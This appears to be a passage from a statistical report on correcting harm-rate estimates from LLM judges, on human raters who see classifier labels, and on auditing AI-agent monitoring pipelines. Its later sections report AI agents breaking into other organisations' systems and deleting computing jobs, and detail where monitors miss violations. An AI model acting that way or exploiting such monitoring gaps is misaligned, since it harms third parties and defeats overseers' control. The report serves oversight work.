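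Their main result is that a judge saves at most half the human labels if it agrees with people no more often than the model it grades gives an acceptable output, because ρ² then can't exceed one half. In a safety evaluation, this limit applies whenever the judge disagrees with people on at least as many outputs as the model gets wrong. Judge A is exactly at this boundary, since it disagrees with people on 4.2% of outputs and the model fails on 4.2%. It saves only a third of the labels. Judge B disagrees with people on 0.8% of outputs while the model fails on 5.8%, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

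Dorner and colleagues also tested real judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Using a judge saved more than half the labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Both judges and the models they grade have improved a great deal since then. In safety evaluations, saving more than half gets harder as models get safer, because once a model fails on only 1% of outputs, a judge has to agree with people on more than 99% of them.

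*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process speech, compared human and judge labels on 500 outputs. The judge and the human raters agreed that 183 were unsafe and 271 were safe. The judge alone called 43 unsafe, and the raters alone called 3 unsafe. With 37% of the outputs unsafe by the human labels, ρ², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels, is 0.68, and a judge like this could make each human label as informative as about three. If the judge had the same error rates on a model with 4% unsafe outputs, ρ² would fall to 0.19, and each human label would be only about a quarter more informative than without the judge.

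The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a more accurate judge than the weighted difference estimator does. Lee and colleagues give a condition for the correction to beat human labels alone. Even with unlimited judge labels, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs must be right 85.4% of the time to meet this condition if half the outputs are harmful, 96.4% if 4.2% are, and 99.0% if 1% are. The condition requires ρ² to be at least one half. At that threshold, the weighted difference estimator needs only half as many human labels, so a judge can still be useful even if the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help.

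A Bayesian model doesn't remove these limits. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) evaluated systems that search for documents before they answer a question. For one system, it added 5,000 answers labelled by GPT-4o mini to 200 labelled by humans, and the Bayesian model accounted for GPT-4o mini's error rates. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The interval for how often the system behaved as intended, which includes declining to answer when the search had failed, narrowed from 9.4 to 8.0 points. The average error of both estimates barely changed.

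This is because GPT-4o mini accepted 43% of the wrong answers as correct. Given its error rates, Dorner and colleagues' formula predicts that the interval for correct answers would narrow by somewhat less than 10%, and it narrowed by 8%. A better statistical model could have extracted little more from those 5,000 labels.

### Planning the number of human labels

Kim turns the same relationship into a way to plan a study. The judge rates everything in a first stage, and people rate a random part in a second. Suppose a study with only human ratings would need n* of them for the precision it wants. Let R² be the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human labels needed alongside N judge labels:

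$$n = \frac{1 - R^2}{\dfrac{1}{n^*} - \dfrac{R^2}{N}}$$

Without the judge, the study in Kim's example would need n* = 200 human ratings. With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 judged outputs, it needs 65. Even unlimited judge labels would reduce that only to n*(1 − R²), or 60, so judging many more outputs helps little. A weak judge helps even less. When R² is 0.1 and n* is 100, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

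For the two invented judges, a team with 10,000 judged outputs would need about 690 human labels with Judge A, or 150 with Judge B, to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. The team has to know R² to choose how many labels to collect, and Kim's method estimates it from a pilot study. That estimate is unreliable when the pilot is small and violations are rare. If 4.2% of outputs are harmful, a pilot of 200 contains about eight harmful outputs, and one or two unusual cases can change the estimate considerably. If the pilot overestimates R², the team will collect too few human labels for the main study.

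People don't have to label every kind of output at the same rate. Kim calculates that labelling more where the judge predicts human ratings poorly can save up to 12.9% of the human labels when the judge's R² is 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for another. The saving is just over 2% when the two values are 0.6 and 0.3.

When harmful outputs are rare, it is more useful to divide them by the judge's label. Half of the outputs Judge A flags are harmful, against 1.3% of those it passes. If people label 111 of the roughly 600 flagged outputs and 389 of the 9,400 others, and the analyst weights each group by its true size, the standard error falls from 0.74 to 0.62 percentage points. Most of the labels still go to outputs the judge passed, because the violations it missed are the largest remaining source of uncertainty.

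### Judge errors on published safety benchmarks

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of hate speech written by language models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They had GPT-5-mini label 16,524 outputs as hateful, not hateful or not applicable (mainly refusals). They then labelled 900 by hand, 100 from each of nine models. The judge's label differed from the human label on 12.4% of these 900. The judge labelled 59 outputs hateful that the humans did not, and the humans labelled 19 hateful that the judge did not.

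Becker and colleagues used the judge's labels without correcting them, but their numbers are enough to apply the difference estimator. The judge labelled 30.6% of all outputs hateful. On the 900 outputs that humans also checked, its rate was 40/900, or 4.4 points, higher than the human rate, so the corrected share is about 26.1%. The standard error is roughly 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the 900 human labels alone, and matching it without the judge would take about twice as many human labels.

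The study also shows how a change of labeller can complicate a comparison between two teams' results. In the original study, people labelled 2,241 outputs from four open models as hateful. In the new study, which used automated labels, the same versions of those models produced 3,346 hateful outputs, a rise of 49%. When GPT-5-mini relabelled the original outputs, it labelled about 12% more of them as hateful than people had, so the change of labeller probably accounts for part of the rise. It could be a large part, because the original annotators also set aside about 2,050 of these models' outputs as not applicable, compared with 344 in the new study. Having people label a few hundred of the four models' new outputs under the original rules would help show how much of the rise comes from the change of labeller.

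Some judges err in the other direction, missing more harm than they falsely report. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this pattern when it compared GPT-4o mini with people on 200 outputs. The two agreed on 93%, a higher rate than for any of the three other judges tested. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with this level of agreement can still misstate a model's harm rate by up to 7 points in either direction. In a comparison of training methods, two models with the same true rate could therefore appear as much as 14 points apart.

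*SARSteer* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* both argue that judge error makes their improvements look smaller than they are, even though one judge was too strict and the other too lenient. This is possible. If a judge has the same sensitivity s and false positive rate f for both models, then

$$m_1 - m_2 = (s - f)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where m is each model's measured rate and π its true rate. Any imperfect judge shrinks the gap, whichever way it leans. At the error rates in the *SARSteer* check, the measured gap would be about 15% too small.

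The argument fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models, which safety training can cause by changing how a model writes. The *SARSteer* judge flagged some harmless outputs because of their topic, so a method that makes a model mention dangerous topics less often could lower its measured rate without making it safer. Suppose two models both give harmful outputs 10% of the time and the judge catches 95% of those. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of one model's harmless outputs and 2% of the other's, their measured rates will be 18.5% and 11.3%. The check in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* is too small to rule this out, because its roughly 14 disagreements are spread over three training methods.

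Model judges and people can disagree even when the judges haven't made a clear mistake. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, compared the majority vote of five model judges with that of three people on 500 outputs. The two votes agreed on whether an output was harmful 89.6% of the time, and agreed more often on whether the model had understood the request and whether it had refused. An analysis of 39 disagreements about harm attributed 24 to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and 5 to clear mistakes by the judges. The difference estimator corrects for all 39 alike, because it estimates how these annotators would have labeled every output.

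### Reusing one model's calibration sample for another

Laboratories compare many models, and labelling a new calibration sample for each is expensive. Correcting every model's score with the same sample would be cheaper, but it doesn't work with the difference estimator, even if the judge's error rates never change. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction also depends on the share of outputs that are harmful, which can differ between models.

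Suppose a team calibrates Judge A on the model with a harmful rate of 4.2% and finds that it must subtract 1.8 points from the judge's figure. The team then tests a model with a harmful rate of 20%. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, Judge A would flag 16.8% of that model's outputs, because its missed violations now outnumber its false positives. Subtracting 1.8 points gives 15.0%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction would return 20%, since it uses the judge's error rates instead of a fixed offset.

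A real judge's error rates vary between the models it scores. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the judge's label differed from the human label on 36% of the outputs from OPT, an older Meta model, 1% of those from GPT-3.5 and none of those from GPT-5-nano. The average correction of −4.4 points makes sense for the whole dataset, but applying it to GPT-5-nano, for which the judge found no hateful outputs, would give a rate below zero.

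The choice of method affected the result of Fiedler's biology comparison, in which a shared calibration put the wrong model first. The table gives the estimated lead of Gemma 3 12B over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Gemma 4 31B was the judge.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge labels | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
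| Rogan–Gladen, shared sample | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate samples | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Weighted difference, separate samples | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

Correcting one model's results with another model's calibration sample produced more error than leaving the judge's labels uncorrected. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by s − f, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so the error from any mismatch between the models grows as the judge gets weaker. Fiedler shows that the difference estimator has the same problem, because the weight that would make it unbiased with another model's calibration sample turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

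The judge's error rates for the two models were far apart in biology, which was a clear warning. There was no such warning in mathematics, where s − f was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, a difference that chance could easily explain, yet the shared sample still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. When two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in the judge's error rates can determine which one ranks higher. Separate samples don't fully solve the problem. With twice as many labels, the weighted difference estimate for biology had an interval from 8.2 to 18.5 points, which misses the true lead of 4.8.

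*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing whether a calibration carries over to a new system before using it there. People label some of the new system's outputs, and the analyst checks whether the human scores differ on average from the calibrated judge's. A system called "Unhelpful" failed this test because the calibrated judge scored its adversarial responses 0.31 too high on average. The paper suggests correcting that system's estimate by adding the average difference found in the test. It also warns against letting a model judge its own outputs without such a check, since models can favor their own writing.

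With as many disagreements as Judge A produces, the test would need about 800 human labels to detect a 2-point shift in the correction 80% of the time, even if the old correction were known exactly. That is more than the 500 the team used to calibrate the judge. With Judge B, the test would need about 160. Justifying the reuse of a calibration sample therefore takes the fewest human labels for judges that need the least correction.

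Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them with their intervals. Some benchmarks already have enough human labels to do this. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), GPT-4o labelled 60,000 outputs from ten models in 12 South Asian languages, and people labelled 3,000 of them, about 300 per model. If people and the judge disagreed about harm on 10% of a model's outputs, its corrected unsafe rate would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points. That is easily precise enough to distinguish Qwen 1.5, which the judge rated unsafe on 49.5% of outputs, from Grok-3, at 1.0%, but not Grok-3 from Claude Sonnet 4, at 2.6%.

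## Human raters who see the classifier's answer first

Double labelling and the difference estimator both need raters who judge each item without knowing the classifier's label. Many teams instead show raters that label and ask them to confirm or change it. This produces a third kind of label, assisted human judgment, which has its own error rates.

Statistical offices had this problem long before language models. Census clerks turn written answers into occupation codes, and other clerks check them. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, calls the check "dependent" if the checker sees the first code and "independent" if not. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent checkers leave half of the wrong codes unchanged. In one sample from the 1965 census, they corrected 53% of the errors in an easy variable, relationship to the head of household,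 and 34% in a hard one, industry. Lyberg concedes that these figures probably understate the checkers' performance, because the three skilled coders who set the reference codes sometimes disagreed with each other.

### How far suggestions move the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 350 crowd workers, who made 7,000 annotations. Most workers read quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes. A control group saw no suggested themes. The other three groups saw themes picked by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with Meta's Llama 3.1, and with a second dataset from Boston.

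The suggestions did not save time. Workers in the New York control group took 54 seconds per quote, while assisted workers took 66 to 91, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as everyone else.

Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the themes it had suggested. Among people who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. A health department reading the assisted labels would have drawn a different conclusion about what persuades people.

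Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. The table gives its F1 scores for some of the themes.

| Theme | Unassisted labels as reference | Assisted labels as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Not wanting to get the virus | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| The post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
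| Average of all 20 themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Neither model had changed a single answer.

These scores can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The themes are subjective, people working alone agreed only weakly on them, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that a tired reader would have missed. But even if the assisted labels are better, they aren't a fair test of GPT-4, because they already contain many of its answers.

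### Who overturns a wrong suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the suggestions so that they could count the ones people missed. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI". They scored the last seven answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

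People caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the numbers that broke the definitions in the instructions. Safety labelling is mostly like this last task, because raters have to apply a written rule. But the experiment had no unassisted group, so some people might have got those tables wrong even without a suggestion.

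About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait of sceptical people may be responsible. Still, two review teams could report different error rates for the same classifier just because one trusts AI more. Hiring only sceptics would be rash, because more than half of the scored figures in this study were wrong, whereas a typical safety classifier is right about nearly every item. With such a classifier, sceptics' needless rejections could easily outnumber the extra errors they catch.

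A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect, and neither did whether the first three suggestions they saw were all correct or all wrong. When workers had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Their accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% without the requirement), but the AI looked better than it was. Requiring a written reason only from moderators who overturn the classifier probably has the same effect. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

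### Corrections based on assisted labels

In the previous section, Judge A flagged 6.0% of outputs and human raters flagged 4.2%. Suppose the raters now see Judge A's label first and overturn only half of the labels they would have disagreed with on their own.

| | Raters don't see the label | Raters see the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the judge | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Flagged only by people | 1.2% | 0.6% |
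| Flagged by people in total | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 71% | 88% |
| Judge's apparent false positive rate | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Standard error of the difference estimate, 500 human labels | 0.94 points | 0.69 points |

The difference estimator subtracts 0.9 points where it should subtract 1.8, and returns 5.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction returns 5.1% as well, because it takes its error rates from the same labels. A parallel run would find half of the true break between the two modes. In general, write m for the judge's rate, h for the rate that blind raters would report and k for the share of overturned labels that survives. The corrected estimate is then, on average,

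$$m - k(m-h) = h + (1-k)(m-h)$$

so it keeps a share 1 − k of the original error, however many items people label. The standard error goes down too, so the worse estimate looks more precise. With 5,000 human labels, its 95% interval would exclude 4.2% altogether.

The measures a careful team would check also improve. Judge A seems more accurate and more useful. Each human label appears to be worth 2.8 labels collected without a judge, but the real figure is 1.5, so a team planning its next study would collect too few human labels. People also agree more with one another. In the Schroeder experiment, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when working alone and 38% when the form highlighted them. Teams normally find high agreement between raters reassuring, and it makes it much easier for the model to pass a test of whether it can replace one of them.

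The correction can also be too large. The equation assumes that raters are equally reluctant to overturn both kinds of mistake, but they may read flagged items closely and skim the ones the judge passed. If they removed every false flag but added only half of the missed violations, the correction would be 2.4 points and the estimate 3.6%, which is too low. Without some blind labels, researchers can't tell whether the correction is too small or too large.

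### Raters who use a chatbot without saying so

Even when a team hides its classifier's label, paid human raters may use a language model to produce their answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers doing a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model.

Newer figures for model use depend heavily on the marketplace. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on two marketplaces in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, where Schroeder and Beck also recruited, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true share there could be anything from about 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, two-fifths of the answers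 came from closely related internet addresses, and some respondents may have been working together.

None of this measures labelling directly. A label takes one click, so raters have less to gain from asking a chatbot, but those who do ask have nothing to paste and so leave less of a trace. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of them had noticed model-written ones. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Both would be weak clues in labelling, because a click has no style and the suspected model users in the drone survey tended to take longer than other people. Six of the 44 researchers had kept model-written answers in their data without any special treatment.

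If a third of the "human" labels are copies of Judge A's, the correction shrinks by a third and the estimate becomes 4.8%. Copying a different model's labels may be nearly as bad. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with unassisted people.

Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, though with so few people that could be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. For labels, a team could mix in items on which experts and the popular models are known to disagree, and look more closely at raters who keep siding with the models.

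### When to show raters a suggestion

Assistance can make people more accurate, which may help a lot on hard items. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers and an AI system at Google DeepMind check 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini for factual errors. The AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of the workers on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using human labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

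The workers' accuracy on those 280 sentences depended heavily on what they saw. Individual workers without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. With the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but no verdict, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided workers on those it had got wrong.

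Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with evidence-assisted workers. Part of that gain may come from practice, since the unassisted labels came from an earlier round, and the same pool of workers reached 90.3% without help in a later round. By that later round, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the classifier's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it. A team that introduces an aid for new raters should probably test it again once those raters have experience.

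Blind rating has drawbacks too. Lyberg calls independent checking slower and more expensive, although Statistics Sweden had largely switched to it by 1986. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* objects that people must apply complicated criteria to long answers without help, and that they interpret the criteria differently and revise them as they go. It proposes that people decide which facts an answer must contain and that a model look for them. Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that non-experts who checked a model's labels could take over much of the work of scarce specialists.

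Whether raters should see the classifier's answer first depends on what the label is for. If the label is used to decide whether a post stays up, the most accurate procedure is best, whether or not it shows raters the answer. If the label is used to evaluate the classifier or correct the rate estimated from it, the rater has to judge first and see the classifier's answer afterwards, if at all.

The same rater can give both a blind label and an assisted one. The rater first answers blind, and the team keeps that answer for calibration. The rater then sees the evidence or the classifier's label and may revise the answer. The team uses the final answer to decide what happens to the item. This takes longer, and raters who know they will get help may not try very hard on the blind answer.

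Random withholding takes less work: the form hides the classifier's suggestion on a random share of items, and only those items go into the calibration sample. Comparing them with the rest also shows how much raters rely on the classifier. The best measure of this is how often raters disagree with its label. With Judge A, they disagree on 4.2% of items when they can't see the label and 2.1% when they can, and about 1,100 items per group give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing the shares of items that raters flag, 4.2% and 5.1%, would take about 8,600 per group.

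The 1970 censuses in Sweden and the United States saved work in another way. Two clerks coded each answer independently, and a third coded it only if they disagreed. A platform could have a person and the classifier label each post first, as long as the third judge doesn't learn which label came from which. If the person and the classifier made the same mistake, no one would notice it. Lyberg cites tests in which an expert found 0.7–1.8% of agreed occupation codes to be wrong, and an error rate of that size would make it hard to measure a violation that occurs in 1% of posts.

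All of these arrangements depend on recording, for each human label, whether the rater saw a suggestion, what it was, and the rater's first and final answers. Without this record, assisted and blind labels look identical in the dataset, and an analyst can't treat assisted judgment as a separate mode.

Model judges need the same protection from earlier labels. Duricic and Lacic (2026) tested this effect on company data in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Putting a wrong earlier label in the prompt prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to that label. Telling the model to disregard the label did not reduce the total effect.

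## Monitoring of AI systems where people review only what is flagged

When AI companies monitor their own AI agents, people never open most of the records, whereas a reviewer who sees the classifier's label first still reads the item. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model called a monitor reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity for people to judge. This is triage again, but the violations may be far rarer than one in a hundred.

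### What Anthropic has published

Several times in 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described the pipeline that monitors its staff's AI agents. The table's first column comes from its February Risk Report and the second from its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Activity screened | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of staff | From 0.02% to all of it, depending on the type of traffic |
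| Flagged | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of monitored traffic |
| Filtered out by a second stage | Share not given | 95% of one monitor's flags |
| Read by a researcher | About 20 transcripts a week | About 50 transcripts a week |
| Confirmed | Nothing that would add significantly to the listed risks | Several dangerous actions, no total |

In February, a researcher read about one transcript for every 500 flags. Other Claude models had dismissed or summarised the rest. The April account gives flags as a percentage and reviews as a weekly count, without the total needed to compare them. It also doesn't give the share of reviewed transcripts that were violations. That share would probably overstate the monitor's precision, because people read the transcripts that later stages picked out as most concerning, not a random sample of flags.

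Anthropic has tested some stages of the pipeline better than others. In February, the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic test cases and nearly all the cases in some smaller sets, but Anthropic had not evaluated the filter that came after it. In April, the company planted five test transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for that stage's sensitivity is 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on sensitivity. Misses at each stage compound, so if a monitor catches 90% of violations and the filter after it keeps 80% of those, the pipeline catches 72%.

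The monitor usually reads an action together with what came before it, so checking a random 25% of actions still covers most of a long transcript. If ten more actions follow a violation, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one of them. At the 0.2% sampling rate that Anthropic uses for some other traffic, the chance is 2%.

Between February and April, the monitor, its coverage and the number of transcripts read all changed. By August, a newer model, Opus 4.8, was doing part of the monitoring, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even a complete series of confirmed incidents would therefore reflect changes in the pipeline as well as in the agents' behavior. A fixed reviewing capacity can also keep the number of confirmed incidents flat. If researchers read 50 transcripts a week and confirm violations in a fifth of them, they record ten violations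 whether the monitor flagged 1,000 transcripts or 10,000.

### What flagged transcripts can't show

In a simpler invented example, a monitor screens 1,000,000 transcripts in a month and flags 2,000. People review all the flagged transcripts and no others, and confirm 400 violations, so precision is 20%. As in the earlier triage example, partial verification bias makes sensitivity look like 100% in these records. The same would happen with any monitor that catches at least one violation.

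The following month, the monitor flags 1,000 transcripts and people confirm 200. The table shows two explanations.

| | First month | Second month, fewer violations | Second month, weaker monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Confirmed | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The company's records would look the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the last row, which nobody can fill in without reading transcripts that the monitor did not flag.

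### Auditing the transcripts nobody flagged

Suppose the company draws 5,000 of the first month's 998,000 unflagged transcripts at random, and people find two violations. That rate, 0.04%, implies about 400 missed violations among all the unflagged transcripts and a sensitivity of about 50%.

Begg and Greenes published the general form of this calculation in 1983, for medical tests. Write q for the share of transcripts that the monitor flags, p for the share of reviewed flags that people confirm and r for the share of violations among the audited unflagged transcripts. The corrected sensitivity is

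$$\hat s = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p + (1-q)\,r}$$

The classifier's estimated recall here is 0.002 × 0.20 divided by (0.002 × 0.20 + 0.998 × 0.0004), or 50%. This calculation weights flagged and unflagged transcripts by their true shares of traffic. An analyst who pooled the 7,000 human-labeled transcripts without weighting them would get a very different result, because flagged transcripts make up 29% of that pool but only 0.2% of traffic.

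| | Pooled labels | Begg–Greenes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.5% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 0.16% |
| Prevalence | 5.7% | 0.08% |

The correction assumes that, among transcripts with the same verdict from the monitor, whether people read a transcript doesn't depend on whether it contains a violation. Random selection guarantees this. If reviewers read only the most alarming flagged transcripts, p comes out too high, and r comes out too high if they read unflagged transcripts because something looked odd.

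Two violations are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the number missed runs from about 50 to 1,440, and the range for sensitivity runs from 22% to 89%. Even if the audit had found no violations, the usual rule of thumb would put the upper limit at three per 5,000 transcripts, which allows for about 600 missed violations and a sensitivity as low as 40%.

An audit of 5,000 transcripts also could not explain the fall in the second month. It would find an average of one violation if there were fewer violations and three if the monitor had become weaker, but either number could easily occur by chance in either case. With 30,000 transcripts, the averages would be six and eighteen, which is usually enough to tell the two explanations apart. Showing that sensitivity is at least 90% would require about 67,000 transcripts with no violations. At Anthropic's pace of about 50 transcripts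 a week, auditing 5,000 would take almost two years, and 67,000 would take about 26 years.

Scaling up from the audit sample also multiplies the auditors' mistakes. Wrongly labelling one harmless transcript a violation adds 200 to the estimated number missed, so a second person should check every violation the auditors find, which takes little work when there are only a handful. Mixing the audit sample into the ordinary review queue, without the monitor's verdicts, keeps the auditors from knowing which transcripts the monitor flagged.

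The nearest thing to such an audit in Anthropic's April update concerns training and testing. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had monitored or scored. They chose "a substantial minority" by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores, and did not see many important misses. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers can't calculate the models' sensitivity from it, because the update doesn't give the number of transcripts read or misses seen, and text searches don't produce a random sample.

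### Auditing where misses are likely

Most monitors can give a suspicion score, and missed violations probably cluster just below the threshold. A risk-weighted audit reads more transcripts there and weights the results, as Pinterest does with its daily sample. If transcript i had a probability π_i of selection, and v_i is 1 when people find a violation in it and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of missed violations is

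$$\hat M = \sum_{i} \frac{v_i}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum covers the audited transcripts. In the running example, the company might split its 5,000 readings evenly between two groups.

| | Borderline score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged transcripts | 50,000 | 948,000 |
| Missed violations among them | 350 | 50 |
| Transcripts audited | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Violations found, on average | 17.5 | 0.13 |
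| Transcripts that each audited one represents | 20 | 379 |

The standard error of the estimated number missed is about 160, compared with 280 for a uniform audit of the same size. A uniform audit would need about 15,000 transcripts to match that.

This precision is partly misleading. In 88% of such audits, people would find nothing in the low-score group, and the estimate would come almost entirely from the borderline one. But even if people find no violations in 2,500 low-score transcripts, that group could still contain up to about 1,140 missed violations. This is nearly twice the upper limit for the whole pool after a uniform audit that finds nothing. Risk-weighted audits are therefore good at counting borderline violations but worse at ruling out a large number of missed violations in the low-score group. A company that uses one should publish the upper limit for that group next to the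 estimate. Taking the score from a different model also helps, because the monitor's most confident mistakes are in its own low-score group.

In a pipeline with several stages, the flags that a later stage discarded are an obvious place to look for misses. Among them, Anthropic found two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it focused on a list of more serious risks. Anthropic still regards both as clear violations of what the user wanted, so whether they count as misses depends on which rule the pipeline is supposed to enforce.

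Checking the flags that the filter drops takes little work. Suppose the monitor raises 10,000 flags a week and the filter drops 95% of them. If reviewers read 300 of the dropped flags at random and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the filter is dropping no more than about 95 violations a week.

### Incidents too rare to find by sampling

Random audits are very unlikely to catch the rarest and most serious incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of test those transcripts covered, and whether there were any other incidents.

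In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that its search for relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident. Auditing the unflagged transcripts among the original 141,000 could not have revealed this omission, because the missing set was never among them. An estimate of sensitivity covers only the items on the list it was measured against, and that list can be incomplete.

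Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four is weak evidence of the scan's sensitivity, which could still be as low as 40%, and the evidence is weaker still if knowledge of the four helped to shape the search. An audit wouldn't establish that the scan missed little, because even if people read 5,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage didn't flag and found no violations, there could still be about 280,000 among them.

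For incidents this rare, the evidence has to come from planted test cases and from incidents found some other way. For a small check of the second kind, reported in the April update, Anthropic collected seven internal transcripts with reckless behavior or security risks, many of which people had noticed independently of the monitoring. The monitor then in use flagged five of them (95% confidence interval: 29% to 96%). Incidents that people notice unaided are probably more conspicuous, so this result may overstate the share of incidents the monitor catches.

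Some incidents never reach a monitor. In one from the August report, recounted by ai.rud.is, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic wasn't monitoring that agent and learned of the incident only from the damage. The company had also generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterward, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

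Sensitivity also counts every violation equally. When Anthropic ran its newer offline monitors on the three break-ins it had analysed, they caught two but missed the one it considers most worrying. A sensitivity of two out of three does not reflect how serious the missed break-in was.

### Alerts that nobody reviews

So far, people have reviewed every flag in the running example. Now suppose half the reviewers are away for a month, as moderators were in 2020, and the rest review a random 1,000 of the 2,000 flags, confirming 200. A default database setting often determines what happens to the other 1,000, and this can matter more than anything the agents did. The last column of the table assumes that the audit again implies about 400 missed violations.

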